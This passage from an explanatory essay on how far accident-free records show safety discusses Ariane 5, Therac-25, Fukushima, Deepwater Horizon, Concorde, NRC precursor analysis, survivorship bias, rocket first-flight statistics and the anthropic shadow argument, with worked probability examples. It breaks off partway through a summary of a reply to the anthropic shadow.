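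The developers could have found the error before launch. They had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. When investigators later ran that test in a simulation, the same failure occurred.

### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Its developers had reused software from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that could stop a dangerous beam, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection.

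Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, describe how one fault caused two overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. An operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator finished editing within that time, part of the software did not detect the change, and the machine could fire a beam with the wrong settings. The hospital had treated more than 500 patients on the machine before the first of these accidents, but treatments without a fast correction provided no evidence about this fault, and operators became faster with practice.

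The Therac-20 had the same fault. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist in Chicago found that students' unusual editing could trigger it on his machine, where it blew fuses and tripped breakers instead of harming patients. Unlike Ariane 4, the Therac-20 did meet the triggering condition, but only with hardware protection in place. The relevant *m* for the Therac-25, which lacked that protection, was therefore zero, even though the software had failed many times on the Therac-20.

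The manufacturer could have checked what the interlocks had been stopping before it removed them. Instead, it left remaining software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis because it judged that extensive testing and use had reduced them. It still put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justification. One of the later overdoses came from a different fault, in which a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped a safety check. This could cause an accident only if an operator pressed a key at that moment.

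### Fukushima and the height of the sea

The oldest reactor at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station began commercial operation in 1971. Over the next 40 years, no tsunami flooded the site. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the station's outside power, and a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high swept around the four worst-hit reactors, which stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. The water flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment, and all three reactors that were running melted down.

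Here the triggering condition was natural, and the station's own record was weak evidence about both the chance of such a wave and whether the reactors would survive it. At 95% confidence, 40 years without such a wave rule out only a chance above about 7% a year. If one came every 100 years on average, there would be a 67% chance of none in 40 years. The station had never operated through a flood of that kind, so its history provided no evidence that the reactors would survive one. Having six reactors did not provide six times the evidence, because a single wave could reach all of them.

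Better evidence came from outside the station. Sand deposits inland were evidence of a great tsunami in the year 869. In 2002 a Japanese government panel estimated a 20% chance within 30 years of a large earthquake that would cause a tsunami, somewhere along the trench off the coast. In 2008 the station's owner, TEPCO, applied the panel's view to the site and calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. Its managers treated the result as hypothetical and asked for further study, while the station's defences were still based on a wave of about 6 metres. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission found that TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power.

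### Why complex software has so many rare triggers

A mechanical part usually fails when a load becomes too great, so engineers know roughly which conditions are dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini note that software tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events. Just thirty settings with two possible values each give more than a billion combinations, and trying them all at one per second would take 34 years.

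Testing removes the faults with common triggers first and leaves those with rare ones. In E. N. Adams's 1984 data on large systems, a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years. One such fault hardly matters to a single user, but a large program may contain many. With 1,000 of them, it will fail about once every five years, usually because of a fault that its owner has never seen. Fixing that fault lowers the failure rate by only a thousandth. If 5,000 customers run the program, each fault will appear about once a year somewhere.

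This means later improvements take a lot of testing. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system whose programmers fixed faults as testing revealed them. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70.

### "Proven in use"

Companies often want to reuse a component because it has worked well elsewhere. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows this if they can show that the component is "proven in use". The claim applies to a specific configuration, and the new conditions must be the same as the old ones or sufficiently close. These conditions include anything that might trigger a hidden fault, such as the environment, the functions performed, the connected systems and the people operating it. Where the conditions differ,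 the company has to analyse and test the effect.

An annex to the standard gives non-binding guidance on how much failure-free history software needs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces its figures. The strictest of the four safety levels requires a chance of failure below 1 in 10,000 each time the system has to act (a "demand"). For 95% confidence at this level, the annex asks for 300,000 demands without a failure. By the rule of three, that record would support a risk of at most 1 in 100,000 per demand, which is the lower end of the level's range.

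Daniels and Tudor list what such a calculation requires. The software version, hardware and operational profile must be identical, and someone must reliably record faults. Any change to the software restarts the count unless engineers can show that it does not affect the earlier data. Ariane 4's record would not have met these requirements for Ariane 5, because the trajectory was different.

They doubt that even these limits are enough, because software depends on its surroundings in ways that users may not recognise. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. A defender of the statistics could correctly reply that four years without a leap day do not match the program's future profile, but this helps only someone who has already thought of leap days. US and European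 aviation guidance is more cautious than IEC 61508, and its current version, DO-178C, gives no method for predicting software failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini see the same difficulty in deciding which earlier products count as similar. They ask whether software that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to software that carries out a pilot's commands in flight, and note that no convincing measure of similarity exists. A company that wants to reuse a component has an incentive to judge its old and new uses similar.

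### Counting exposure to each condition

Anyone who wants to rely on a safe record can check it in four steps:

1. List the conditions that could cause the catastrophe. Useful places to look are the limits written into the design, protections that the new system lacks, and extreme natural events.
2. Count the separate occasions on which the system met each condition with the same protections it will have in future.
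3. Calculate a bound for each condition from that count, and combine it with how often the condition is likely to arise in the new use.
4. Where the count is too small, create the condition in a test, find other evidence about it, or avoid operating in it.

Counting separate occasions matters because a system can run for many hours in much the same conditions. A thousand copies of the leap-year program would run for a total of 35 million hours in those four years without running on a 29 February. Combinations of conditions need their own counts, because a drone that has flown safely in fog and in high wind may never have flown in both at once.

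The fourth step would have been fairly cheap for Ariane 5 and possible for the Therac-25. Nobody could have tested Fukushima's reactors with a real tsunami, but engineers could have worked out which equipment would flood at each height and moved some of it.

This check cannot cover triggers that nobody has thought of, but the record as a whole gives some evidence about them. If the drone keeps flying in the same mix of circumstances and its trips are independent, 10,000 safe trips suggest that its total risk, including the risk from unknown triggers, is at most about 3 in 10,000 per trip. The record no longer supports that limit when the mix changes, because an unlisted condition may become common without anyone noticing.

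A detailed log can at least be used to estimate how often new circumstances will arise. The Good–Turing method does this by counting the circumstances that appear only once in the log. If 50 of the drone's 10,000 trips each involved a combination of circumstances recorded on no other trip, about 0.5% of future trips should bring a combination that is not in the log. But this works only if the log includes the detail that matters. A log of air temperatures would have listed the shuttle flight of January 1985 as mild, because it was 66°F at launch. After days of severe cold, however, the seals had warmed only to 53°F, according to *Representation and Misrepresentation*.

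## Does the record count the right events, and would they have been noticed?

A log can also be misleading if the events recorded in it have little to do with the catastrophe. By 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without a lost-time injury, one that keeps a worker off the next shift. Managers from BP, which had hired the rig, and Transocean, which owned it, were aboard that day, partly to congratulate the crew. That evening the crew lost control of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The blowout killed 11 people and sank the rig.

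### Injury rates and major accidents

The seven years were fair evidence about injuries. If about 125 people were aboard at any time, the record covers roughly 875 person-years, and the rule of three puts the upper bound on a worker's risk of injury at about 1 in 290 per year. But for blowouts it covers only seven rig-years, which is consistent with a blowout risk of up to 35% a year.

The two kinds of accident also have different causes. Handrails and hard hats prevent injuries, but crews control a well with cement, heavy drilling fluid and valves. Donald Winter, who chaired the National Academy of Engineering's investigation of the blowout, said that reducing lost time and checking workers' boots "really doesn't have much to do with system safety" (Insurance Journal, 2012).

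BP had confused personal safety with process safety before. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by James Baker, then examined all five of the company's US refineries. It distinguished personal safety (accidents such as falls, which mostly hurt one worker) from process safety (leaks, fires and explosions). It found that BP had greatly improved its injury rates and had mistaken this for a sign of acceptable process safety, which created "a false sense of confidence". The panel was not asked to investigate the explosion, so its finding does not prove that this mistake caused it.

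Injury rates are useful evidence about the risk of explosions only if they differ between safe and dangerous refineries. They may differ somewhat, since a company careful enough to prevent falls may also be careful about explosions. But suppose half of refineries have good process safety, and injuries are falling at 80% of those and 70% of the rest. Learning that injuries are falling at a refinery then raises the probability that it has good process safety only from 50% to 53%. At BP, the panel found significant problems with process safety culture at all five refineries, even though injury rates had improved.

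Leaks, overdue inspections and faulty alarms are more useful to count because they are more closely linked to explosions. The panel found that BP did not make sure its own standards for equipment inspections, critical alarms and emergency shutdown devices were met on time. BP could have counted these lapses even when no one was hurt.

After the Macondo blowout, the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, said a "single incident" should not cast doubt on the whole industry, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. One blowout is weak evidence about how often blowouts happen. But the National Academy of Engineering and the National Research Council examined how the companies had managed the well and blamed "a deficient overall systems approach to safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety seemed to be an afterthought before the BP oil spill*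 (2011).

### Failures that nobody notices

Even a record of the right kind of failure may leave out most of the cases. Suppose people notice only a fraction *d* of failures, at random. If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance that a trial produces a failure someone notices is *dp*. After *n* trials with no failure noticed, the rule of three therefore gives a bound on *dp* instead of *p*:

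*dp* ≈ 3/*n*

*p* ≈ 3/(*dn*)

If a laboratory has run 10,000 blood tests and no doctor has reported a wrong result, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.03%, provided doctors would notice every wrong result. If they would notice only one in ten, because the others look plausible, the upper bound is 0.3%, or about 30 wrong results in those 10,000 tests.

| Share of failures noticed | Bound after 10,000 trials with none noticed | Failures expected at that risk |
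|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 3 |
| 50% | 0.06% | 6 |
| 10% | 0.3% | 30 |
| 1% | 3% | 300 |

The laboratory cannot learn *d* from a record with no failures in it. It could give doctors 20 deliberately altered results in an exercise and count how many they catch. If they catch two, the best estimate of *d* is 10%, but at 95% confidence it could be as low as 1.8%, which would raise the bound to 1.7%. Even that bound holds only if the altered results are no easier to spot than real mistakes.

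Nobody overlooks the loss of an airliner, so *d* is close to 1 for crashes. But *d* can be far lower when harm appears slowly or has other possible causes. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed an unexplained skin injury after treatment on the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. Therac-25 machines had already overdosed patients in Georgia and Ontario, but the manufacturer replied that its machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

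Faults in backup equipment can stay hidden until someone tests it or needs it. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) list of 2024 events includes a failed gasket in an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick nuclear plant, and gives its duration as 195 days. A reactor can run normally with a faulty emergency generator, so months of uneventful operation are little evidence of whether the generator would work.

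### Failures recorded without their type

Sometimes people notice a failure but do not record what kind it was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how this missing detail affects claims about reliability. One of its examples is a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre a vehicle's driving software proposes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative).

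A simpler case with invented numbers shows why the type of failure matters. Suppose a good monitor and a bad one both intervene needlessly once in a million decisions, but the good one misses a danger once in a billion decisions and the bad one once in 100,000. An assessor is 99% sure that a monitor is good, then learns that it failed on its latest decision.

| Entry in the log | Probability that the monitor is good |
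|---|---|
| Needless intervention | 99% |
| Failure of unknown type | 90% |
| Missed danger | 1% |

The 90% averages over both types of failure. It correctly summarizes what the assessor knows, but if the failure was a missed danger, the assessor is far too confident.

Using conservative Bayesian inference, Salako and Muhammad found that the missing detail makes no difference while the record contains no failures, but can matter a great deal after the first one. In their example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails on no more than about 1 in 9 billion decisions. The monitor then makes about 900 billion decisions without a failure, which is enough to make the assessor 95% confident in a slightly weaker limit, before failing once.

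How many further decisions without a failure would restore the 95% confidence depends on how the assessor treats the two types:

- If the assessor counts all failures together, it takes roughly 10 billion.
- If the log gives the type, and the assessor believes that each type has a probability of at least 1 in a quadrillion, it takes about 10 trillion.
- If the log gives the type, but the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one type of error, no number is enough. In the worst case, the error that occurred is one that a good monitor never makes.

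When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest. Their targets are illustrative, and they assume that the log includes every failure and has no labelling mistakes. Labelling can be difficult. If a monitor makes a car brake and nothing happens, the braking may or may not have been necessary, and engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

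### Concorde's clean record

The supersonic airliner Concorde carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident. On 25 July 2000, an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a metal strip that had fallen from another airliner. A tyre burst, fuel from a ruptured tank caught fire, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground.

Concorde's twenty-four-year record covers relatively little flying, because few Concordes flew and they flew much less than other airliners. BEA's *Concorde Accident Report* (2022), by France's air accident investigators, compares how much several aircraft types had flown by the time of the crash. The last column of this table gives the upper bound that each total would support if it included no fatal accidents.

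| Aircraft | Hours | Flights | Bound per flight from a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A300 | 5,645,000 | 3,468,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Airbus A310 | 7,258,000 | 2,755,000 | 1 in 920,000 |
| Airbus A340 | 2,757,000 | 439,000 | 1 in 150,000 |
| Airbus A330 | 1,193,000 | 417,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Concorde | 235,000 | 84,000 | 1 in 28,000 |

The A300 and A310 had suffered fatal accidents, so their rows show only how much more a record of that size could have established if it had contained none.

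Suppose an ordinary jet had a fatal accident once in a million flights. If Concorde had been ten times as dangerous, it would still have had a 43% chance of completing 84,000 flights without one. Even the crash did not show whether Concorde was more dangerous than an ordinary jet, because one fatal accident in 84,000 flights is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any risk from about 1 in 3.3 million to 1 in 15,000 per flight.

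### What the tyre failures revealed

Concorde's tyres had failed often enough to provide better evidence. BEA listed 57 earlier bursts or deflations, about one for every 1,500 flights. Twelve damaged the wings or fuel tanks, and in six of those, debris punctured a tank. None of the 57 led to a ruptured tank, a fire or a serious loss of power in two engines at once. The aviation journalist David Learmount reported that, after the crash, French and British investigators judged tyre blow-outs "not an improbable event on Concorde".

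A *precursor* is a recorded event in a sequence that could end in catastrophe, such as a fuel tank puncture. Concorde had about one puncture per 14,000 flights. For the risk of a crash from this cause to stay below 1 in a million per flight, no more than about 1 in 70 punctures could end in a crash. Six punctures without a crash are consistent with any chance of a crash per puncture up to 39%. The record therefore could not show that the chance was as low as 1 in 70, and anyone who believed it was had to rely on engineering analysis.

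In June 1979, two tyres failed on a Concorde taking off from Washington. Debris made holes in three tanks, and fuel leaked at 4 kilograms per second. The crew landed safely 24 minutes later. A study by the manufacturer, Aérospatiale, concluded that tyre bursts were more likely and more dangerous than regulators had assumed when they certified the aircraft. Airlines then had to fit stronger wheels and tyres, install a system to detect underinflated tyres and inspect the tyres before every take-off.

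The study judged the risk of fire to be limited, partly because the holes and the leak at Washington had been small. After tests of direct punctures in 1980, the engineers decided that the underside of the wings did not need extra protection.

In the 2000 crash, a piece of the tank about 32 centimetres square broke away. BEA ruled out a direct puncture. It thought a heavy piece of tyre might have struck the full tank and pushed the fuel hard enough to force the panel outwards, although tests did not reproduce the rupture. The earlier punctures had drawn attention to the right hazard but gave little indication of how large a leak could be.

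### How a precursor becomes a probability

The NRC has a programme for estimating how close each event at an American nuclear plant came to damaging the reactor's core. It set up the programme after a review in 1978 recommended making more use of operating data and the Three Mile Island accident followed in 1979. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method:

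1. Reviewers read the event reports that plants must submit. They set aside about 85% as unlikely to be precursors.
2. Analysts take a computer model of the plant, which contains sequences of failures that could damage the core and a probability for each failure. They change the model to match the event.
3. If something happened that could have started an accident, such as a loss of outside power, they treat it as certain and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would also fail. This is the *conditional core damage probability*.
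4. If equipment was faulty but nothing started an accident, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

Suppose a storm cuts off a reactor's outside power while one of its two emergency generators is out of service. If the other generator fails 1 time in 50, and operators then fail to cool the reactor in time on 1 occasion in 10, the conditional probability of core damage is 1 in 500. Now suppose there is no accident, but a broken generator raises the yearly chance of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000. If nobody repairs it for six months, the fault adds 5 in 100,000 to the chance of core damage.

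The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally classes an event as a precursor if the probability that it would lead to core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if that probability is at least 1 in 1,000. In February 1996, a transformer fault during a storm cut off outside power at Catawba 2, a reactor in South Carolina. A breaker failed to close, so one emergency generator could not supply its circuit for almost two and a half hours. The NRC estimated the probability of core damage given these failures at 1 in 500, which made the event a significant precursor.

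Faults that overlap in time need to be analyzed together. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, the NRC's analysts considered cracked nozzles and damage to the reactor vessel head together with problems in the emergency cooling system, where a screen might have clogged and the high-pressure pumps might have failed. They estimated that these conditions added about 1 in 170 to the chance of core damage, although no core damage occurred.

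These estimates depend on what plants report and what the models include. Plants do not usually have to report a fault in one part of a system with several backups, so analysts can miss overlapping faults. Most of the models also leave out fires and floods inside the plant, which analysts have to assess separately.

### Do precursors show that the defences work?

An operator could object that a precursor is a success for the design, because something failed and another barrier prevented a disaster. This is partly right, since a barrier that holds in many independent events is probably reliable. The NRC also excludes routine reactor shutdowns in which the safety equipment worked, because they carry little risk.

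A precursor shows that a barrier held. How worrying it is depends on how many barriers were left and whether one cause could defeat them all. Suppose each remaining barrier fails independently 1 time in 100. The last column adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that disables every barrier at once.

| Barriers left | Chance of disaster if failures are independent | Chance with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
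| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 910 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |

If the same cause can make all the barriers fail, the third barrier adds almost no protection. Counting how often each barrier has worked may not reveal this problem, because the shared cause may never have occurred.

The study after the Washington incident assessed the risk of fire under a separate heading from the risks to Concorde's engines and fuel supply. It concluded that the two engines on one side could keep running for at least 20 minutes despite a leak. In the 2000 crash, one burst tyre led to a fire and a severe loss of thrust from both left engines. BEA's *Recommendations* (2022) includes a finding, made three weeks after the crash, that the tyre's destruction had damaged the aircraft's structure and systems.

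Before Concorde returned to passenger service in November 2001, engineers fitted tyres that were harder to burst and lined some of the fuel tanks with Kevlar. The liners could slow a leak if a tyre did burst.

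## What is missing when only survivors have records?

Concorde flew again after its crash, but many systems do not return after a disaster. The operator closes, the manufacturer withdraws the design, or the company replaces the managers. The operators still in business will then have mostly clean records, even if they are just as dangerous as the ones that closed. *Survivorship bias* is the error of judging from the cases that lasted when the failed ones are missing from the data.

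The same problem affects advice about management. Stanford GSB (2004) describes research by Jerker Denrell on why failures are hard to study. Companies with bad strategies either fail or change course, so information about those strategies becomes scarce. Companies also promote managers with good results and remove those with poor ones. Ambitious managers who copy the people at the top may therefore take the same risks as people who never got promoted.

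### A hundred operators and a clean decade

Suppose 100 operators each have a 10% chance of a disaster every year, and any operator that has a disaster closes. Each operator's chance of going ten years without one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about 35 will still be in business, all with perfect records. They are no safer than the 65 that closed, and three or four of them will probably have a disaster in the following year.

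Pooling the survivors' records makes the error worse. The 35 survivors have 350 years of operation between them without a disaster, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.9% a year, less than a tenth of the true risk. The bound is too low because the calculation excludes all 65 operators that had disasters. Including the roughly 300 years they ran before closing gives 65 disasters in about 650 operator-years, which is the correct 10% a year.

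Now add 100 safer operators, each with a 1% yearly chance of disaster.

| Yearly risk | Operators at the start | Still operating after ten years | Disasters expected in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |

A customer who picks one of the 125 survivors at random has a 72% chance of getting a safer operator, up from 50% at the start. The clean decade is useful evidence, but more than a quarter of the survivors are still of the dangerous kind, and the chosen operator has a 25% chance of a disaster in the next ten years.

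If only one operator in ten had been safer at the start, a survivor would have a 22% chance of being one of them. A clean decade also does little to identify the very safest operators, because about 99 of 100 operators with a yearly risk of 0.1% would survive the decade, compared with 90 of 100 at 1%.

In this example, every surviving operator has a clean record, so the customer can't use clean records to choose between two operators of the same age. Length of survival is more useful. Two clean years shift the odds only to about 1.2 to 1, so an operator that has lasted ten years is a better choice than a newcomer.

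### Airline records

Real operators may differ too little in safety for their records to distinguish them. *Airline Safety*, a study in *Management Science*, found that the accident records of US domestic airlines differed by less than chance alone would normally produce. Passengers who chose the US airline with the cleanest record would therefore have been choosing mainly on the basis of luck. The differences among international airlines were large and statistically significant, so their records were a better guide to safety.

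Slides from NEXTOR (1998), an aviation research group, compare three kinds of American jet airline from 1987 to 1996. The risk of death per flight was 1 in 7 million on the large established airlines, 1 in 3 million on new entrants and zero on established regional airlines. None of these differences was statistically significant. Even if the new entrants had been as safe as the large airlines, the chance of at least one major crash among them would have been roughly 40%.

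The new entrants had one fatal crash in 3 million flights, the ValuJet disaster of 1996. According to INFORMS's *Head to Head, No Proof Major Airlines Are Safer* (1999), the crash caused widespread concern about new airlines and helped put several of them out of business. (Arnold Barnett, the expert who made the comparison, disclosed that a law firm had hired him to defend ValuJet.) ValuJet merged with AirTran Airways the next year and took its name. Anyone who later looked up the new airlines still flying could have missed both the ValuJet crash and the safe flights of airlines that had closed without a fatal crash.

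### Managers who were lucky

Companies that select managers by their results face the same difficulty, and near misses make it worse. A near miss leaves a manager's record clean, and people tend to rate the manager as if the project had simply succeeded, as participants did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment.

A company that counts only failures loses much of the information about how careful its managers are. Suppose 10% of a careless manager's projects fail and another 40% are near misses, while a careful manager's figures are 1% and 4%. After three projects, 73% of careless managers and 97% of careful ones will have no failures, so a clean record multiplies the odds that a manager is careful by only 1.3. If the company also counts near misses, only 12.5% of careless managers will have a clean record, compared with 86% of careful ones, and a clean record multiplies the odds by almost 7.

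### When a recovery is better evidence than repeated success

A long run of successes is also weaker evidence if each success makes the next one easier. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) gives the conditions under which someone who fails and then succeeds is more likely to be good than someone who succeeds twice.

In their model, half of the people or firms are of high quality and half of low quality, and each makes two attempts. The first attempt succeeds for 60% of the high-quality group and 40% of the low-quality group. Success brings money or support that makes the second attempt easier, so the chances rise to 70% and 59.5%. Failure uses up resources, and the chances fall to 50% and 5%. Out of 1,000 starters, this gives:

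| First attempt | Second attempt | High quality | Low quality | Share of high quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 210 | 119 | 64% |
| Failure | Success | 100 | 15 | 87% |
| Success | Failure | 90 | 81 | 53% |
| Failure | Failure | 100 | 285 | 26% |

The second success reveals little about those who succeeded the first time, because by then almost anyone can succeed. Very few low-quality starters recover from a failure, so a recovery is strong evidence of quality. The odds of high quality in the two cases are:

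Failure, then success: (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.5 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 6.7 to 1

Two successes: (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (0.7 ÷ 0.595) ≈ 1.8 to 1

Recovery is the better sign whenever the first product is larger than the second. In this example, the low-quality group's chance of recovering must be below about 19%; at 20%, two successes are slightly better evidence. The reversal also depends on failure making the next attempt harder, and on extra resources helping the low-quality group proportionally more. If resources raised everyone's chances in the same proportion, two successes would always be the better sign.

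Denrell and colleagues found patterns that fit the model in hockey and music. Only 7.5% of Canadian players in the National Hockey League had missed out on the country's junior league, but they earned 11% more than the others. Early rejection might have motivated them, and the data cover only players who kept going, so the comparison is itself subject to survivorship bias. Motivation cannot explain the music results, because a song's quality does not change after a slow start. In an online experiment, people could see which songs earlier visitors had downloaded most. Among songs that ended up equally popular, those with a slow start tended to be better, as measured by the choices of people who could not see the download counts.

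Neither example involves accidents, but the model could also apply to an airline whose early success pays for newer aircraft and more experienced crews. Its later safe years would then be weaker evidence of good management. Denrell and colleagues also suggest that organisations with flawless records may be worse at handling failure than those that have failed and recovered, because nobody has "stress tested" them. The model predicts this under certain conditions, and Denrell and colleagues did not test the prediction on organisations.

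A past disaster is not a reason for customers to prefer a supplier. In the example of the 200 operators, past results do not affect later risk. If an operator there could stay open after a disaster, one that had a disaster in its first year and then nine clean years would have only a 19% chance of belonging to the safer group, compared with 72% after a clean decade. Even in the model, recoveries are rare, and more than twice as many high-quality starters succeed both times as fail first and then recover.

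### Counting everyone who started

To correct for this, an analyst should choose a *reference class*, the group of past cases used to estimate a risk, that includes every operator that started, whether or not it is still operating. The analyst counts each operator's use from its first day until it has a disaster, closes for another reason or reaches the present. Closing for another reason does not count as a failure.

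Rocket launches suit this method because they are hard to hide and historians keep lists of them even after the company that launched them no longer exists. The Space Review's *First flight facts* counted the first flights of new rockets worldwide between 1980 and March 2002. Of the 29 first flights, 14 (48%) failed, compared with about 6% of all launches. Experienced companies failed on 33% of their first flights and novices on 73%.

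The novices' failure rate then fell to 57% on second flights and 33% on third flights. The Space Review attributes the fall as much to firms that did not survive their second launch as to learning. The percentages fit eight failures in 11 first flights and four in seven second flights, so four of the 11 novice rockets apparently had no second flight in the data. Anyone who judged novices by their third flights would miss many of the rockets that had failed and dropped out.

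In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018), NASA analysts Cross and Vesely included only developers with at least five successful launches. These developers had 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of new rockets, or about 10%. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration's draft *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025) reports 19 failures in 67 first and second flights by new operators, or 28%.

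Only part of this gap is due to experience. Cross and Vesely also counted an existing rocket as new if it had, for example, a different engine or booster arrangement. Such a rocket is probably less likely to fail than a completely new design.

The class of developers with five successes is reasonable for predicting how an experienced developer's next rocket will perform, because that developer already belongs to it. It would be badly misleading for a newcomer, which may never reach five. In general, a reference class can depend on facts available before the flight, such as the developer's experience, but should not depend on what happened afterwards, such as whether the developer stayed in business.

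US regulations require something close to this. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the operator's risk estimate must take into account "all previous flights of vehicles developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once the rocket has flown twice, the estimate must include all of its own flights, and the FAA advises operators to keep including those of similar rockets. After an accident, an operator normally cannot produce a clean record by fixing the fault and discarding the earlier flights.

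Deciding which rockets are similar still takes judgment. When the FAA divided the 67 flights by the operators' experience and whether the engine was new, one group had 10 failures in 14 flights. The other two had failure rates of 15% and 19%, too close to justify treating them separately. The FAA also suggests giving less weight to past rockets when there is little public information about them. But companies that failed early may leave the least information, so following this advice could again undercount failures.

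### Where the full list does not exist

The method works for airliners for much the same reasons as for rockets. Investigators record fatal crashes even if the airline later closes, and official statistics usually include its flights. Calculating a crash rate requires both the number of crashes and the number of flights.

A complete list is much harder to compile for small suppliers, abandoned prototypes or projects that companies cancelled in private. Nobody may have recorded them when they started, and their owners have little reason to publish the failures. Even a partial list can show how much the risk estimate depends on the missing information. Suppose a licensing office knows when 65 of the 100 dangerous operators closed, but not why. If every closure followed a disaster, the risk was about 10% a year. If none did, there were no disasters in about 650 operator-years, and the upper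 confidence bound on the annual risk is below 0.5%. The office can't tell from the survivors' clean records which estimate is closer to the truth without finding out why the other operators closed.

Even a complete register can contain too few cases to estimate the risk precisely. For example, only a handful of organisations have ever flown people into orbit. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

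## Does humanity's survival so far show that global catastrophes are unlikely?

Humanity has never gone extinct, but nobody could be alive to observe a different record. This is an *observer selection effect*, a limit on the evidence that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. Some researchers conclude that our survival so far is almost worthless as evidence about the risk of catastrophes that kill everyone. Others think it is ordinary evidence of safety, like an accident-free record for a rocket or a reactor.

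### The anthropic shadow

Scientists estimate the risk of huge asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions partly by counting past ones. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that these counts are too low, because a catastrophe that wiped out our ancestors cannot be in our past. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that nobody could observe.

Their simplest model has two numbers. *P* is the chance that a catastrophe, such as a giant eruption, happens in a given period, and *Q* is the chance that humans survive it. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, with *P* at 50% and *Q* at 10%. On 500 planets there is no eruption. On the other 500 there is one, and people survive on only 50. So 550 planets still have people, and 50 of those (9.1%) have an eruption in their past. In general, the share is

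*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Ćirković and his co-authors divide the true chance by this share to get an overconfidence factor:

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) ÷ *Q*

Here it is 0.55 ÷ 0.1 = 5.5, and they conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times what people would estimate from the past. The factor grows as the event becomes deadlier:

| Chance that humans survive the event | Factor if the event has a 50% chance | Factor if it has a 1% chance |
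|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 99 |

The overconfidence that comes from estimating a catastrophe's probability from the historical record grows without limit as *Q*, humanity's chance of surviving the catastrophe, approaches zero. "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to kill everyone.

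The argument applies to hazards that could have destroyed our ancestors, that scientists understand poorly, and whose frequency they estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Evidence from beyond Earth reduces the problem. For example, astronomers can count nearby asteroids directly, and they can use the stars in our neighbourhood to estimate the chance of a star passing close to the Sun.

The argument also applies to particle colliders, which some people feared might set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The physicists Hut and Rees replied that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, in collisions more energetic than any collider's, without causing such a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues answer that nobody would have survived to observe one, so the Earth's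 survival is not evidence that these collisions are safe.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, tried to avoid this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that these disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

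### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow is "essentially irrelevant to estimating risks". He starts with an ordinary coin and changes one thing at a time:

1. Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how biased it is. He should become confident that the chance of heads is close to the share of heads he saw.
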